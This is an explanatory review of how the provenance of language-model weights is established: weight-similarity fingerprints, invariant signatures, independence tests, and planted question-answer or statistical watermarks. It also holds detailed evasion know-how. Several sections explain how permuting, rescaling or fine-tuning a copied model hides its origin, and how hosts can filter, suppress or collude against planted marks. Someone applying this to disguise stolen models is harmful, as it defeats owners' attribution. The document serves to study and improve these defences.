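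Merges within one family create the opposite difficulty. All fine-tunes of Mistral-7B resemble each other so closely that a merge has a high cosine similarity even with fine-tunes that contributed nothing to it, so the examiner can establish the family but not the parents. Monarch-7B is a merge of three closely related models. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered its published proportions to within about 0.01, but their tool still labelled the result "ambiguous" because the fitted mixture reduced the unexplained part of the model by only 22% compared with the best single parent. The tool requires a reduction of at least 30% before it reports a merge, because a model that isn't a merge can reach about 25% by chance.

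Some models combine both kinds of inheritance. FuseLLM is Llama-2-7B trained to imitate the combined outputs of Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. *AttnDiff* reports that its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama-2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0.00 with MPT. Under Shao and colleagues' definition, only Llama-2 is a parent. Chang and colleagues also count formal distillation as descent, though not training on another model's synthetic text alone, so OpenLLaMA and MPT could also count as parents under their definition. The choice of definition also affects Cisco's test results. If the four-layer model inherited no weights from its 12-layer teacher, it is a missed derivative under Cisco's definition, but "unrelated" is the correct answer under Shao and colleagues' narrower one.

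## Can a weight comparison see through changes that leave the model's behaviour intact?

Comparing two models weight by weight works only if each weight in the derivative is still in the same position as the weight it came from. But weights can change position without changing the model's answers. The same model can be stored as an enormous number of equivalent files, and someone who wants to hide its origin can switch from one to another.

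### Two neurons that trade places

An example network has two inputs, two neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own two weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron has the weights (1, −2) and the other has (3, 1). The second layer has the weights (2, 1), so it doubles the (1, −2) neuron's output and adds the (3, 1) neuron's output. For the input (1, 1), the two sums are −1 and 4. The −1 becomes 0, so the network's output is 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

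Now swap the neurons. The rows of the first layer become (3, 1) and (1, −2), and the second layer becomes (1, 2). The output for (1, 1) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 0, which is still 4. It stays the same for every other input too, because the network adds the same two numbers in a different order. But the cosine similarity between the old and the new first layer is only

(1 × 3 + (−2) × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) / (√15 × √15) = 2/15 ≈ 0.13

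Rescaling has a similar effect. If someone multiplies the weights going into the (1, −2) neuron by 10 and divides the weight coming out of it by 10, the two factors cancel and the output doesn't change. The first layer is now (10, −20) and (3, 1), and its cosine with the original is 0.69. This only works if multiplying the neuron's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. That is true of ReLU, the function used in the example, but not of GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2. Llama-type models use a layer with two input matrices and apply a smooth function like GELU to only one of them, so a launderer can rescale the other.

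Layers of this kind are called feed-forward layers or MLPs. Llama-2-7B has 32 of them, each with 11,008 neurons. The neurons in each layer can be arranged in 11,008! different orders, a number with nearly 40,000 digits, without changing the model's behaviour.

Ordinary reuse almost never changes the order of a model's neurons. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights and quantization rounds them, both in place, and merging by averaging only makes sense if the neurons of both models line up. The reordering in GGUF conversion is an exception, but it follows a known pattern that an examiner can reverse. A test set of ordinary derivatives therefore contains hardly any reordered models, and a method that fails on reordered models can still get a perfect score on it.

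In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compared the weights of 52 pairs of small networks. In 30 pairs, one network descended from the other through fine-tuning, added noise, pruning or quantization. In the other 22, the networks were independent or one had only learned to imitate the other. Plain cosine similarity separated the two groups perfectly, with average scores 76 standard deviations apart. The paper's own method also separated them, with a gap of 53. Reordering the neurons reduced the gap for plain cosine similarity to 2.1.

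The researchers repeated the reordering on fine-tunes of four public models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The cosine similarity between Llama-2-7B and its chat version dropped by 0.993, which leaves at most 0.007 because a cosine can't exceed 1. OpenLLaMA, which another team trained from scratch, scored 0.089 against the same base model. An examiner who ranked suspects by cosine would therefore have put OpenLLaMA above the reordered chat version.

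### Quantities that stay the same

The way around this is to compare something that the change cannot affect. In the small network, such a quantity is the product of the two layers:

2 × (1, −2) + 1 × (3, 1) = (5, −3)

After the swap, the product is 1 × (3, 1) + 2 × (1, −2), which is also (5, −3). After the tenfold rescaling, it is 0.2 × (10, −20) + 1 × (3, 1), again (5, −3). The product leaves out the step that turns negative sums into zero, so it isn't what the network computes. That doesn't matter for identification as long as the product depends on the weights and stays fixed when someone rearranges them.

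In general, reordering replaces the first layer *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and the second layer *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ, where *P* is a matrix that shuffles rows. In the product of the two layers, *P*ᵀ and *P* cancel.

Attention layers contain similar pairs. The query matrix *W*_Q and the key matrix *W*_K affect the attention scores only together, so a launderer can multiply *W*_Q by an invertible matrix *C* and *W*_K by the inverse transpose of *C*, which leaves *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ unchanged. The value and output matrices, which determine what an attention layer passes on, form another such pair. Models such as Llama mark word positions by rotating the queries and keys, so their query-key pairs allow only those *C* that commute with the rotations.

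A launderer can also reorder the main channel, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, by adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This reorders the rows and columns of *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ but leaves its singular values unchanged. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and reordering rows or columns only relabels those directions. The first layer of the small network has singular values of 3.19 and 2.19 both before and after the swap. The tenfold rescaling changes them to 22.4 and 3.13, so an examiner can't rely on the singular values of a single matrix and has to take them from a product in which the rescaling cancels.

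HuRef, one of the two best methods on LeaFBench, handles the main channel differently. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, HuRef multiplies products of weight matrices by the embeddings of some chosen tokens (the vectors the model stores for them). If *E* holds these embeddings, a typical term is *EW*_Q*W*_Kᵀ*E*ᵀ. Anyone who reorders the main channel must also reorder the embeddings, so the reordering cancels at both ends of the term, and *C* cancels in the middle. The examiner then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' terms.

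The choice of tokens creates a risk of false accusations. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic search for tokens that would make Llama-2-7B resemble Qwen1.5-7B, an unrelated model. After 100 rounds, the similarity between the models' HuRef features had risen from 28% to 95% without any change to either model. An examiner can probably prevent this by choosing the tokens without the accuser's involvement.

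*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which compares models without using tokens. It computes the query-key product and the value-output product for each layer and keeps their largest singular values, because earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mainly affects the small ones. It then finds the best match between the two models' layers, so the models can have different numbers of layers. An enlarged version of Mistral-7B with 11 billion weights scored 0.976, near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues prove that an invertible *C* changes neither product if it leaves the attention layer's output unchanged.

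Two disguised copies of Llama-2-7B, one rescaled and one reordered, both again scored 0.976 on GhostSpec. The plain cosine fell to 0.597 for the rescaled copy and 0.386 for the reordered one. Only the rescaled copy was a real test of GhostSpec, because the reordering affected feed-forward layers, which GhostSpec doesn't read.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to compare Huawei's disputed Pangu Pro MoE with other models. Of these, Qwen2.5-14B and one of its fine-tunes were the most similar to it. This agrees with the anonymous group's finding, though Wang and colleagues say that confirming it would need further evidence.

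SELF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the singular values of *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn. Reordering the main channel doesn't change the smaller matrix. *C* changes it from *X* to *C*ᵀ*X*(*C*ᵀ)⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in total. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, and SELF classifies a pair as related if it is below 24.

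Zhang and colleagues checked these guarantees on Meta's OPT-1.3B. Reordering the main channel changed the query weights by a combined 2.7 million and the fingerprint by 0.005. Multiplying the query and key matrices of the first eight layers by random invertible matrices changed the query weights by 4.8 million and the fingerprint by 0.026. In both cases the model's raw output scores changed by less than 0.0003, as expected from rounding errors. OPT doesn't rotate queries and keys, so it allows a wider choice of *C* than Llama does.

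Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space but not in which directions. Two independent models can be alike in that respect, which makes them harder to tell apart. GhostSpec gave the unrelated OPT-6.7B a similarity of 0.50 with Llama-2-7B, while the lowest score Wang and colleagues list for a Llama derivative was 0.89. This gap is clear but much narrower than for methods that keep more of the matrix.

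PDF, which had the highest AUC on LeaFBench, lacks this kind of protection. Reordering doesn't affect the standard deviations it compares, but rescaling does. The benchmark's 13 techniques include no function-preserving change to the weights, so its results don't show how much this weakness matters.

### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury compare the whole product of two layers' weight matrices instead of just its singular values. Most current models consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input vector and pass on the sum. Multiplying a block's last matrix by its first gives a square matrix *M* with one row for each number in that vector.

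The entries of *M* can't serve directly as a fingerprint, because training tends to make the diagonal entries large and mostly negative, even in unrelated models. A test based on this feature alone had an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry. For example, if *M* has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), the diagonal averages −4, and subtracting it leaves (1, 1) and (2, −1). In small GPT-2-style models, this step reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

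The method then scales each remainder to length 1, finds the best match between the blocks of the two models and averages the cosines. Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves *M* as it was, so the score cannot change. The table gives the AUC on the 52 pairs of small networks:

| Change to the derivative | Plain cosine | Singular values of single matrices | Centered residual signature |
|---|---|---|---|
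| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reordering | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong rescaling | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0 means every disguised derivative looked less related to its source than every unrelated network did. The singular values fail for the reason shown in the small example. Rescaling alone did not affect plain cosine, perhaps because the comparison treated each neuron separately, which removes the neuron's scale.

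On public models, the signature gave Llama-2-7B a similarity of 0.995 with its chat version and 0.996 with Vicuna, another fine-tune. CodeLlama, which Meta trained for much longer on code, scored 0.336. That was still far above the seven independent models with a similar architecture, none of which scored above 0.0004.

Reordering neurons hides the relation between two models from a naive comparison but doesn't remove any of the evidence, so another way to detect the relation is to search for the matching that puts the neurons back in place. One such method, Re-Basin with a correction for scale, also kept an AUC of 1.00 throughout. It took 388 milliseconds per pair of 30-million-weight models, compared with 5 milliseconds for the signature.

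Thakur and Khoury state several limits. Both models must have the same depth and width, so a copy with added layers or a narrower main channel can't be compared. The score is symmetric, so it can show common ancestry but not which model came first. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because few independently trained models share an architecture. The threshold is the highest score of any unrelated model, and with seven unrelated models the method can guarantee only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight, however wide the gap between related and unrelated models' scores.

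The remaining limit is that the signature would no longer match if someone rotated the main channel, mixing its numbers instead of just reordering them. Thakur and Khoury argue that rotation would change the outputs of models like Llama, because their normalization layers multiply each number in the channel by its own learned factor. The argument fails if all these factors are equal. Thakur and Khoury know of no widely used model where they are, but a launderer doesn't have to follow standard practice.

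### Working out what a launderer can change

In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) study which weight changes leave a transformer's behaviour intact, rather than looking for one quantity that never changes. Nearly all current language models are transformers. According to the paper's proof, the normalization layers can absorb a reordering of the embedding dimensions, flipped signs and one common scaling factor, but most other changes to the embeddings would alter the output. The rotations that mark word positions limit what a launderer can do to the query and key matrices. Apart from adjustments that follow from the changed embeddings, the theorem allows only rotations compatible with those already there.

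The method, also called AWM, first compares the two models' embeddings for the words that both vocabularies contain to work out the new order and the flipped signs. After reversing these changes, it compares the query and key matrices using centered kernel alignment, the measure behind REEF, which ignores rotations and scaling by a common factor. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

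AWM separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated pairs without an error, whereas HuRef detected 86.7% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. One derivative, Qwen2.5-Coder, had 5.5 trillion more tokens of training than its parent. HuRef scored that pair within the normal range for unrelated models, while AWM scored it 135 standard deviations above the unrelated average. All 60 derivatives came from ordinary development, such as fine-tuning, pruning or adding image input. The result is therefore strong evidence that AWM tolerates these kinds of changes, but the claim that it withstands deliberate rearrangement depends on the theorems.

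Those theorems may not cover every change that leaves the model's behaviour intact. Wang and colleagues disguised Llama's attention layers by rotating and rescaling the query and key matrices in opposite ways. The theorem in *AWM* allows for rotations and one common scaling factor, but not for different factors in different parts of the matrix. A proof of invariance covers only the changes it considers, and someone may later find another that also preserves behaviour.

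Other methods compare what happens inside the models as they run. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from brain research that finds groups of neurons that tend to be active together. It runs both models on ten texts, extracts 64 groups from each and checks whether the activity of any two groups rises and falls together. Reordering the neurons should make no difference, because the same ones still respond together. Llama-2-7B and its chat version had a correlation of 0.949.

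However, the reported score is the highest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations, and the highest of so many can be large by chance. Liu and colleagues also count models of different sizes from one developer, such as Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B, as related, even though they need not share any weights. Their method may therefore detect similar training as well as inheritance, which is a problem for anyone trying to prove that someone copied a file.

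### Testing whether two models are independent

All the scores above need a threshold based on a limited sample of unrelated models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance if the two models had started from separate random weights. They treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with separate starts count as independent even if their developers used the same data or one model was trained on the other's outputs.

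Zhu and colleagues propose separate tests for what they call the constrained and unconstrained settings. The constrained test makes two assumptions about one of the models, A. First, every order of A's neurons must have been equally likely before training, which is true of the usual random starting weights. Second, training must treat neurons the same way in every position, so that shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. Common training algorithms such as Adam meet this condition, but an algorithm that gave each position its own learning rate would not. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, requires a more general version of the proof.

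Under these assumptions, training could just as easily have produced A with its neurons in any other order. If a second model, B, is unrelated to A, the real A is no more likely to resemble B than a shuffled copy of A is. The examiner can make, say, 99 shuffled copies, measure how similar each one and the real A are to B, and check where the real A ranks. An unrelated A would rank first in only 1 of 100 cases, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.01.

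A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffled copies, which is far too slow with billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues instead compute the cosine between every neuron in a layer of A and every neuron in the same layer of B, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total. If B descends from A, each neuron should match the one in the same position. If the models are unrelated, the order of the matches is random. With ten neurons, a random matching would reproduce the original order only about once in 3.6 million (10!) attempts. The p-value is calculated directly from the correlation between the two orders.

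This works even when the resemblance is weak, because each neuron only has to be more similar to its counterpart than to the other neurons. Llemma is a mathematics model made by training a Llama 2 model on about 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used in the original training. Zhang and colleagues found a plain cosine of 0.010 between Llemma and Llama-2-7B, but the independence test still gave a very small p-value.

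Zhu and colleagues applied the constrained test to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, 12 of them fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine trained independently. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama-2-70B.

The assumptions concern only A. A developer who tests a suspect against its own model knows how it trained that model, so it doesn't have to trust the suspect's maker. Whatever the maker did, an unrelated model will get a p-value below 0.01 only once in 100 tests. But the test can easily miss a real copy. If someone fine-tunes A and then shuffles the neurons, the matching no longer follows the original order and the p-value probably won't be small. A small p-value is therefore strong evidence of a common origin, but a large one doesn't rule it out. The constrained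 test also needs two models with the same architecture.

The unconstrained test is designed for that situation. It makes no assumptions about training and allows for both deliberate evasion and altered architecture. It first matches the two models' hidden neurons by their activations, so shuffling the neurons doesn't affect the result, and then measures how similar the matched models are. The output was close to zero for every related pair that Zhu and colleagues tried, including some in which they had retrained entire layers from scratch. The test also identified derivatives after changes that evade HuRef.

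It can also examine individual parts of a model. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. It also found the layers that Mistral-7B shares with StripedHyena-7B, a model with a different architecture.

The trade-off is that the test no longer gives an exact p-value. Its output behaves like one in practice, since the values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. That is a reasonable check for moderate values, because about seven of the 141 should fall below 0.05. But 141 pairs are far too few to confirm that unrelated models would produce an output of one in a million or lower only once in a million comparisons. The pairs also come from only 21 models, so they aren't independent.

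An examiner can run the constrained test first and use the unconstrained one if the result is unremarkable or the architectures differ. The choice of test could matter a great deal in a legal dispute, because only the constrained test supports a statement about the probability of a false accusation, based on facts about the accuser's own training. An unconstrained result can show only that no unrelated pair examined so far has looked like this one.

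### Slightly altered behaviour and hidden weights

The guarantees in this section apply to changes that leave the outputs exactly as they were, but a launderer only needs the model to remain useful. By accepting a small loss of quality, they may be able to move the fingerprint far enough to hide the model's origin. In one small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered their own score to the level of an unrelated model while the network's error rose by only 1.5%.

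A launderer can also fine-tune a model after rearranging its weights. When Thakur and Khoury reordered and rescaled their small networks and then briefly fine-tuned them, the margin of the centered signature fell only from 53 to 49 standard deviations. The invariant removes the effect of the rearrangement, so light fine-tuning is no harder to handle than it would be on its own.

None of these methods works on a model whose weights the examiner can't read. A launderer who only offers the model as a service has no reason to rearrange the weights, because nobody outside will compare them. Function-preserving changes don't affect methods that compare answers, since the answers stay the same, but on LeaFBench even the best of these methods missed more than half of the derivatives. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted third party gets temporary access to both sets of weights once the owner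 has reported a suspicion. A weight comparison can then confirm that a hosted model is a copy, but the owner first needs other evidence strong enough to persuade or compel the host to hand over the weights.

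## Do marks planted in a model last, and against whom?

For a model behind a chat interface, a planted mark can be more reliable than comparing ordinary answers. In one of the two main designs, the model memorises secret questions and their answers. In the other, its answers on one chosen topic have a statistical bias that only the owner can measure.

### Secret questions and answers

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) is an early version of the first design. The owner writes ten secret questions, each a mix of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and trains the model to answer all of them with the Japanese word for hedgehog. To keep the training from damaging the model, the owner adds five ordinary instructions for each secret question, making 60 examples in total. Training a Llama 2 model with 13 billion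 weights on these examples takes less than a minute on one graphics card. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret questions and counts how many it answers with the chosen word.

The paper's best result, 100% recall after fine-tuning for all 11 models, comes from a variant that needs white-box access, because the owner attaches a small withheld component to the suspect's weights for the check. With the variant that works through a chat interface, average recall was only 32% to 78%, depending on the model. Recall improved when the secret question read like a conversation ("Please decrypt this message") and the training covered only the answer, not the jumble. With both changes, recall was 100% in 11 of 12 tests on models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and 75% in the other.

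Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, wanted to plant thousands of question-answer pairs with natural questions. To choose each answer, their method ranks the model's possible next tokens by probability, skips the top ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. For instance, when asked for the official language of Germany, an unmarked model would say "German" and the marked one says "Deutsch". Before the model was trained on these pairs, the chosen answers had an average probability of 1.4%.

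These answers are unusual but not absurd, so the model needs little adjustment to learn them. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests. When they paired natural questions with random answers instead, performance fell once they planted more than 256 pairs.

The disadvantage is that an innocent model may also say "Deutsch" now and then, so one match proves little and the owner has to count. Because the method chooses among three tokens at random, an unrelated model matches with a probability of at most one in three. For 1,024 pairs and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's inequality gives a threshold of

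1,024/3 + √(1,024/2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 401 matches.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, about 788 of the 1,024 pairs (77%) survived, nearly twice the threshold. With 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived. Without the training steps that protect the model's usefulness, 97% of the 1,024 pairs survived, but the model's average test score fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

### A bias that adds up

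In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) make a model slightly more likely to produce certain tokens whenever it answers in a chosen domain, which is French in the main experiments. The method uses no fixed prompt-response pairs.

For each possible previous token, a secret key splits the vocabulary in a random-looking way into 25% "green" tokens, which the marked model produces more often in French text, and 75% "red" ones. The same token can be green after one token and red after another, so nobody without the key can tell which tokens are green. To plant the mark, the owner freezes a copy of the model and computes what its token probabilities on French text would be if each green token's odds against a red one were about 55 times higher. The owner then trains the released model to match these altered probabilities on French text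 and the original ones on everything else.

To verify the mark, the owner asks questions in French and counts green tokens in the replies. An unmarked model knows nothing about the key, so on average a quarter of its tokens will be green. In a reply of 200 tokens, that is 50. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1.

Suppose the suspect's reply contains 70 green tokens, 20 more than expected. That is 20/6.1 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations above the expected count, and an unmarked model would produce a count that high about once in 2,000 replies. Gloaguen and colleagues accept one false alarm in a thousand, which corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so 69 green tokens out of 200 would be enough. Their full test also ignores repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens and makes a small correction for tokens that follow the same word.

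A single reply reveals only a strong bias, but the owner can detect a weaker one by combining many replies. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the mark so that only 27% of the tokens are green. One reply would then contain about 54 green tokens, which is only 0.65 standard deviations above average and too few to prove anything. In 1,000 replies, or 200,000 tokens, the same 27% is more than 20 standard deviations above average. The real figure would be lower because of the repeated pairs, but a hundred times as much text still makes the same bias about ten times easier to distinguish from chance. Combining replies doesn't help in this way with a memorised answer, because repeating the question doesn't recover an answer the model has lost.

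Planting this mark costs about $6 in computing time for the models tested, and a check with 1,000 questions costs about 20 cents. Accuracy on a set of French tests barely changed, but when another language model graded ordinary French answers from 0 to 10, the average for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.9 to 4.8. French-speaking users would probably notice the drop in quality. A weaker bias would do less damage, but each check would require more questions.

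### Survival under ordinary reuse

Gloaguen and colleagues planted all three kinds of mark in the same models and then changed the models in ordinary ways. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives the share of five separate checks that identified the model.

| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | Statistical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 100% | 100% | 100% |
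| 4-bit quantization | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Alpaca, low-rank fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Alpaca, full fine-tuning | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Dolly (general questions), low-rank | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Dolly, full | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mathematics problems, low-rank | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Mathematics problems, full | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, gave the same perfect results for the statistical bias. Their results for Instructional Fingerprinting were worse, and no fine-tuning run left more than 20%. The five checks query the same trained model, so they measure how much the verdict depends on chance in the replies but not how much it would vary with retraining. The perfect results for the statistical bias are still convincing because they repeat across three models and many kinds of change.

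The way a host sets up its service can disable a memorised mark. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a standing instruction to advertise the company's name before answering, detection of Instructional Fingerprinting fell to 0% on Llama-3.2-1B and 20% on Qwen2.5-3B, but stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1-8B.

They did not test merging, but *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did, with its own memorised mark. The model gives the secret reply, "I AM A LIVE", only if a question is written in a particular style, such as Shakespearean prose, and also contains certain word substitutions. Training examples with only one of these cues teach it to answer normally when the other is missing.

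Xu and colleagues merged each marked model with an unmarked model of the same architecture in varying proportions. They used two common methods. Task arithmetic adds up each parent's changes to a shared base, while TIES first discards small and conflicting changes. The table gives the share of trigger questions that still drew the secret reply, with task arithmetic first and TIES second.

| Weight of the marked model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Falcon3-7B |
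|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 99% / 100% |
| 50% | 97% / 99% | 87% / 97% | 95% / 100% |
| 40% | 66% / 94% | 1% / 90% | 77% / 100% |
| 30% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 78% | 18% / 100% |
| 10% | 0% / 4% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 100% |

Merging a marked model equally with another leaves the mark almost intact, but giving the marked model a slightly smaller share can wipe it out. On Llama-3-8B, recall under task arithmetic drops from 87% at a 50% share to 1% at 40%. This is probably because a memorised reply appears only while it is more probable than the normal answer, and merging shrinks the weight changes that make it so. A cosine comparison would easily detect a 40% share. A statistical bias might also fade gradually rather than vanish, since the owner can make up for a weak signal by collecting more replies, but this is untested.

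### Why two tests of the same scheme disagree

Xu and colleagues also tested Instructional Fingerprinting on Mistral-7B. The model still answered 100% of the secret questions correctly after fine-tuning on either Dolly or the conversation dataset UltraChat. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the same scheme scored 0% in 10 of 18 fine-tuning runs on general or mathematical data.

The papers' different ways of counting don't explain their different results. Xu and colleagues report the share of secret questions that get the right reply. Gloaguen and colleagues use a more lenient measure, counting a check as successful if at least one of its eight questions gets the right reply. Their 0% means that none of the 40 replies, from five checks of eight questions each, was correct.

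The amount of fine-tuning differed a great deal. Xu and colleagues used only low-rank fine-tuning, on 5,000 shortened examples from each dataset. Gloaguen and colleagues trained on all 52,000 examples in Alpaca three times. The models also differed. Mistral-7B was a base model, which continues text and isn't trained as an assistant, while the other three were instruction-tuned and two of them were much smaller.

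The results are closer when the test conditions are more similar. With Llama-3.1-8B and Dolly, the combination most similar to the Mistral test, Gloaguen and colleagues found 60% after low-rank fine-tuning and 100% after full fine-tuning. Model size and the choice of data therefore probably account for much of the gap. Long training can't be the whole explanation, because the original 2024 tests also used three passes through each dataset and still yielded at least 75%. Those tests used base models with at least 7 billion weights, so the starting model may matter as well, but nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

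The results for Scalable Fingerprinting differ just as sharply. In one paper, 77% of pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, while in the other, no check succeeded after it. The papers used different tests. Nasery and colleagues planted single-token answers and checked only that token. Gloaguen and colleagues planted long replies with the unusual token in third place, and counted a match only if the whole reply was exactly right. A single changed word later in the reply would therefore prevent a match, and the owner needs 401 matches. Gloaguen and colleagues also took the secret questions from Dolly, so fine-tuning on Dolly may have taught the model normal answers to the questions that carried the mark.

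Some of their figures for this scheme are hard to explain. On Llama-3.1-8B, detection was 0% under a standing instruction to acknowledge the user's question first, but 100% under an instruction to answer only questions about the weather. The zeros show that the scheme can fail in a realistic setting, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would fail if its inventors had set it up.

### Persistence against concealment

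Instructional Fingerprinting lasts comparatively well because its questions look unlike anything a user would write. Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to inputs similar to the new training data. Nasery and colleagues give this explanation for their finding that random questions persist better than natural English questions with random answers. But a host can easily spot a question made of jumbled Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters and refuse to answer it.

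Xu and colleagues measured both properties for four marks in Mistral-7B. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. At a perplexity of 410, the next token is about as hard to guess as one drawn from 410 equally likely candidates. The last column gives the detection rates from a test designed to elicit the secret reply without the secret question.

| Mark | Perplexity of the questions | Recall after Dolly | Recall after UltraChat | Found by probing |
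|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 410 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DNF, Shakespearean prose | 104 | 76% | 89% | 0% |
| HashChain | 38 | 0% | 0% | 10–50% |
| DNF, program code | 13 | 34% | 98% | 0% |

HashChain uses ordinary questions and assigns each a different one-word answer with a cryptographic hash. It is harder to find than Instructional Fingerprinting, but light fine-tuning erased it completely. The two versions of DNF fall between these methods, and the one with the more conspicuous questions survived fine-tuning on Dolly better. Marks that are easier to find therefore tend to last longer, but not always, since the code version had the most natural questions and still kept 98% after fine-tuning on UltraChat. In the probing test, the tester also already knows which reply to look for. A real adversary would have to recognise the reply as strange, although that would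 be fairly easy with an unexplained "I AM A LIVE".

The best mark therefore depends on who has the model. A strongly memorised, outlandish mark works best against someone who fine-tunes the model for their own purposes without knowing about the mark, but it is also the first one that a host who screens incoming questions will find. A faint mark with natural questions gets past the screening, but an earlier user may already have erased it by training the model on customer emails. An owner usually can't choose which of the two to guard against, because a leaked model may pass through several ordinary users before it reaches a dishonest one.

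An opponent may also retrain the model specifically to remove a planted mark, and *MEraser* (2025) reports that this can work.

A statistical bias avoids much of the conflict because its persistence doesn't depend on strange questions. Gloaguen and colleagues asked another language model to pick out the questions and replies used for verification. This model caught those of Instructional Fingerprinting while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of genuine ones, but it caught none of the French questions and relatively few of the French replies. It had no information about the method, so the test shows only that the mark escapes a general-purpose filter.

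They also tried five attacks on their own mark. Two trained the model further on French conversations, one with low-rank training and one with full training. The other three told the model to answer only in English, forced every reply to open in English, and reworded the replies with a program designed to remove this type of bias. Every 1,000-question check still succeeded. The rewording weakened the signal considerably, but about 50 questions were enough to detect it. Each attack weakens the bias without removing it, so the owner can compensate by asking more questions.

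The remaining weakness is that a host who knew the topic could block every question about it. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge this, though turning away all French speakers would be expensive. They argue that outsiders can't test for the bias without knowing where to look. That seems to offer less protection than a secret key. They tried French, medicine and mathematics, and an informed adversary would have far fewer plausible topics to consider than possible keys. A narrower topic would be harder to guess, but blocking it would turn away fewer users. These tests are also milder than the attack in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, whose adversary evaded most of ten schemes.

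### Exposure through use

An owner who asks a model a secret question reveals the question to the host, who can log it. A court may also require the owner to present the question and its answer openly. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume that a mark is public and useless once they have tested it.

Instructional Fingerprinting is very vulnerable under this assumption because its ten questions all share one answer. A host who has seen a single exchange can suppress that word and disable the other nine questions too. The DNF trigger follows a rule that can generate new questions indefinitely, which helps if a list of questions leaks, but its reply is also fixed, so a host can suppress it in the same way.

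An owner with thousands of independent pairs can afford to use some up. Suppose each check uses up 100 pairs. By the formula above, the owner then needs 52 matches for a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. If 60% of the pairs survived fine-tuning, a check would produce 60 matches on average and succeed about 95% of the time. A stock of 8,192 pairs would last for about 80 checks, which may be enough for a few lawsuits but not for routine monitoring of every chatbot on the market.

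Licensees can also find marks by comparing their copies. An owner who licenses a model to many companies may give each copy its own set of pairs, to find out which one leaked. If three licensees run their copies side by side, the answers will differ exactly where one copy has a mark and the others don't. The group can then refuse those questions or give the majority's answer.

Nasery and colleagues counter this by assigning every pair to a random selection of copies. In their simulation with 2,048 copies, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving a given pair. Any three copies therefore share 1.4% of the pairs (0.243³), or about 29 out of 2,048. The three copies agree on those pairs, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal them. The owner identified at least one of the three copies almost every time once the total exceeded 2,048 pairs. The number of pairs required rises steeply with the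 size of the group, but a larger group also needs more computation because it has to run every copy for every question. The simulation did not combine collusion with fine-tuning.

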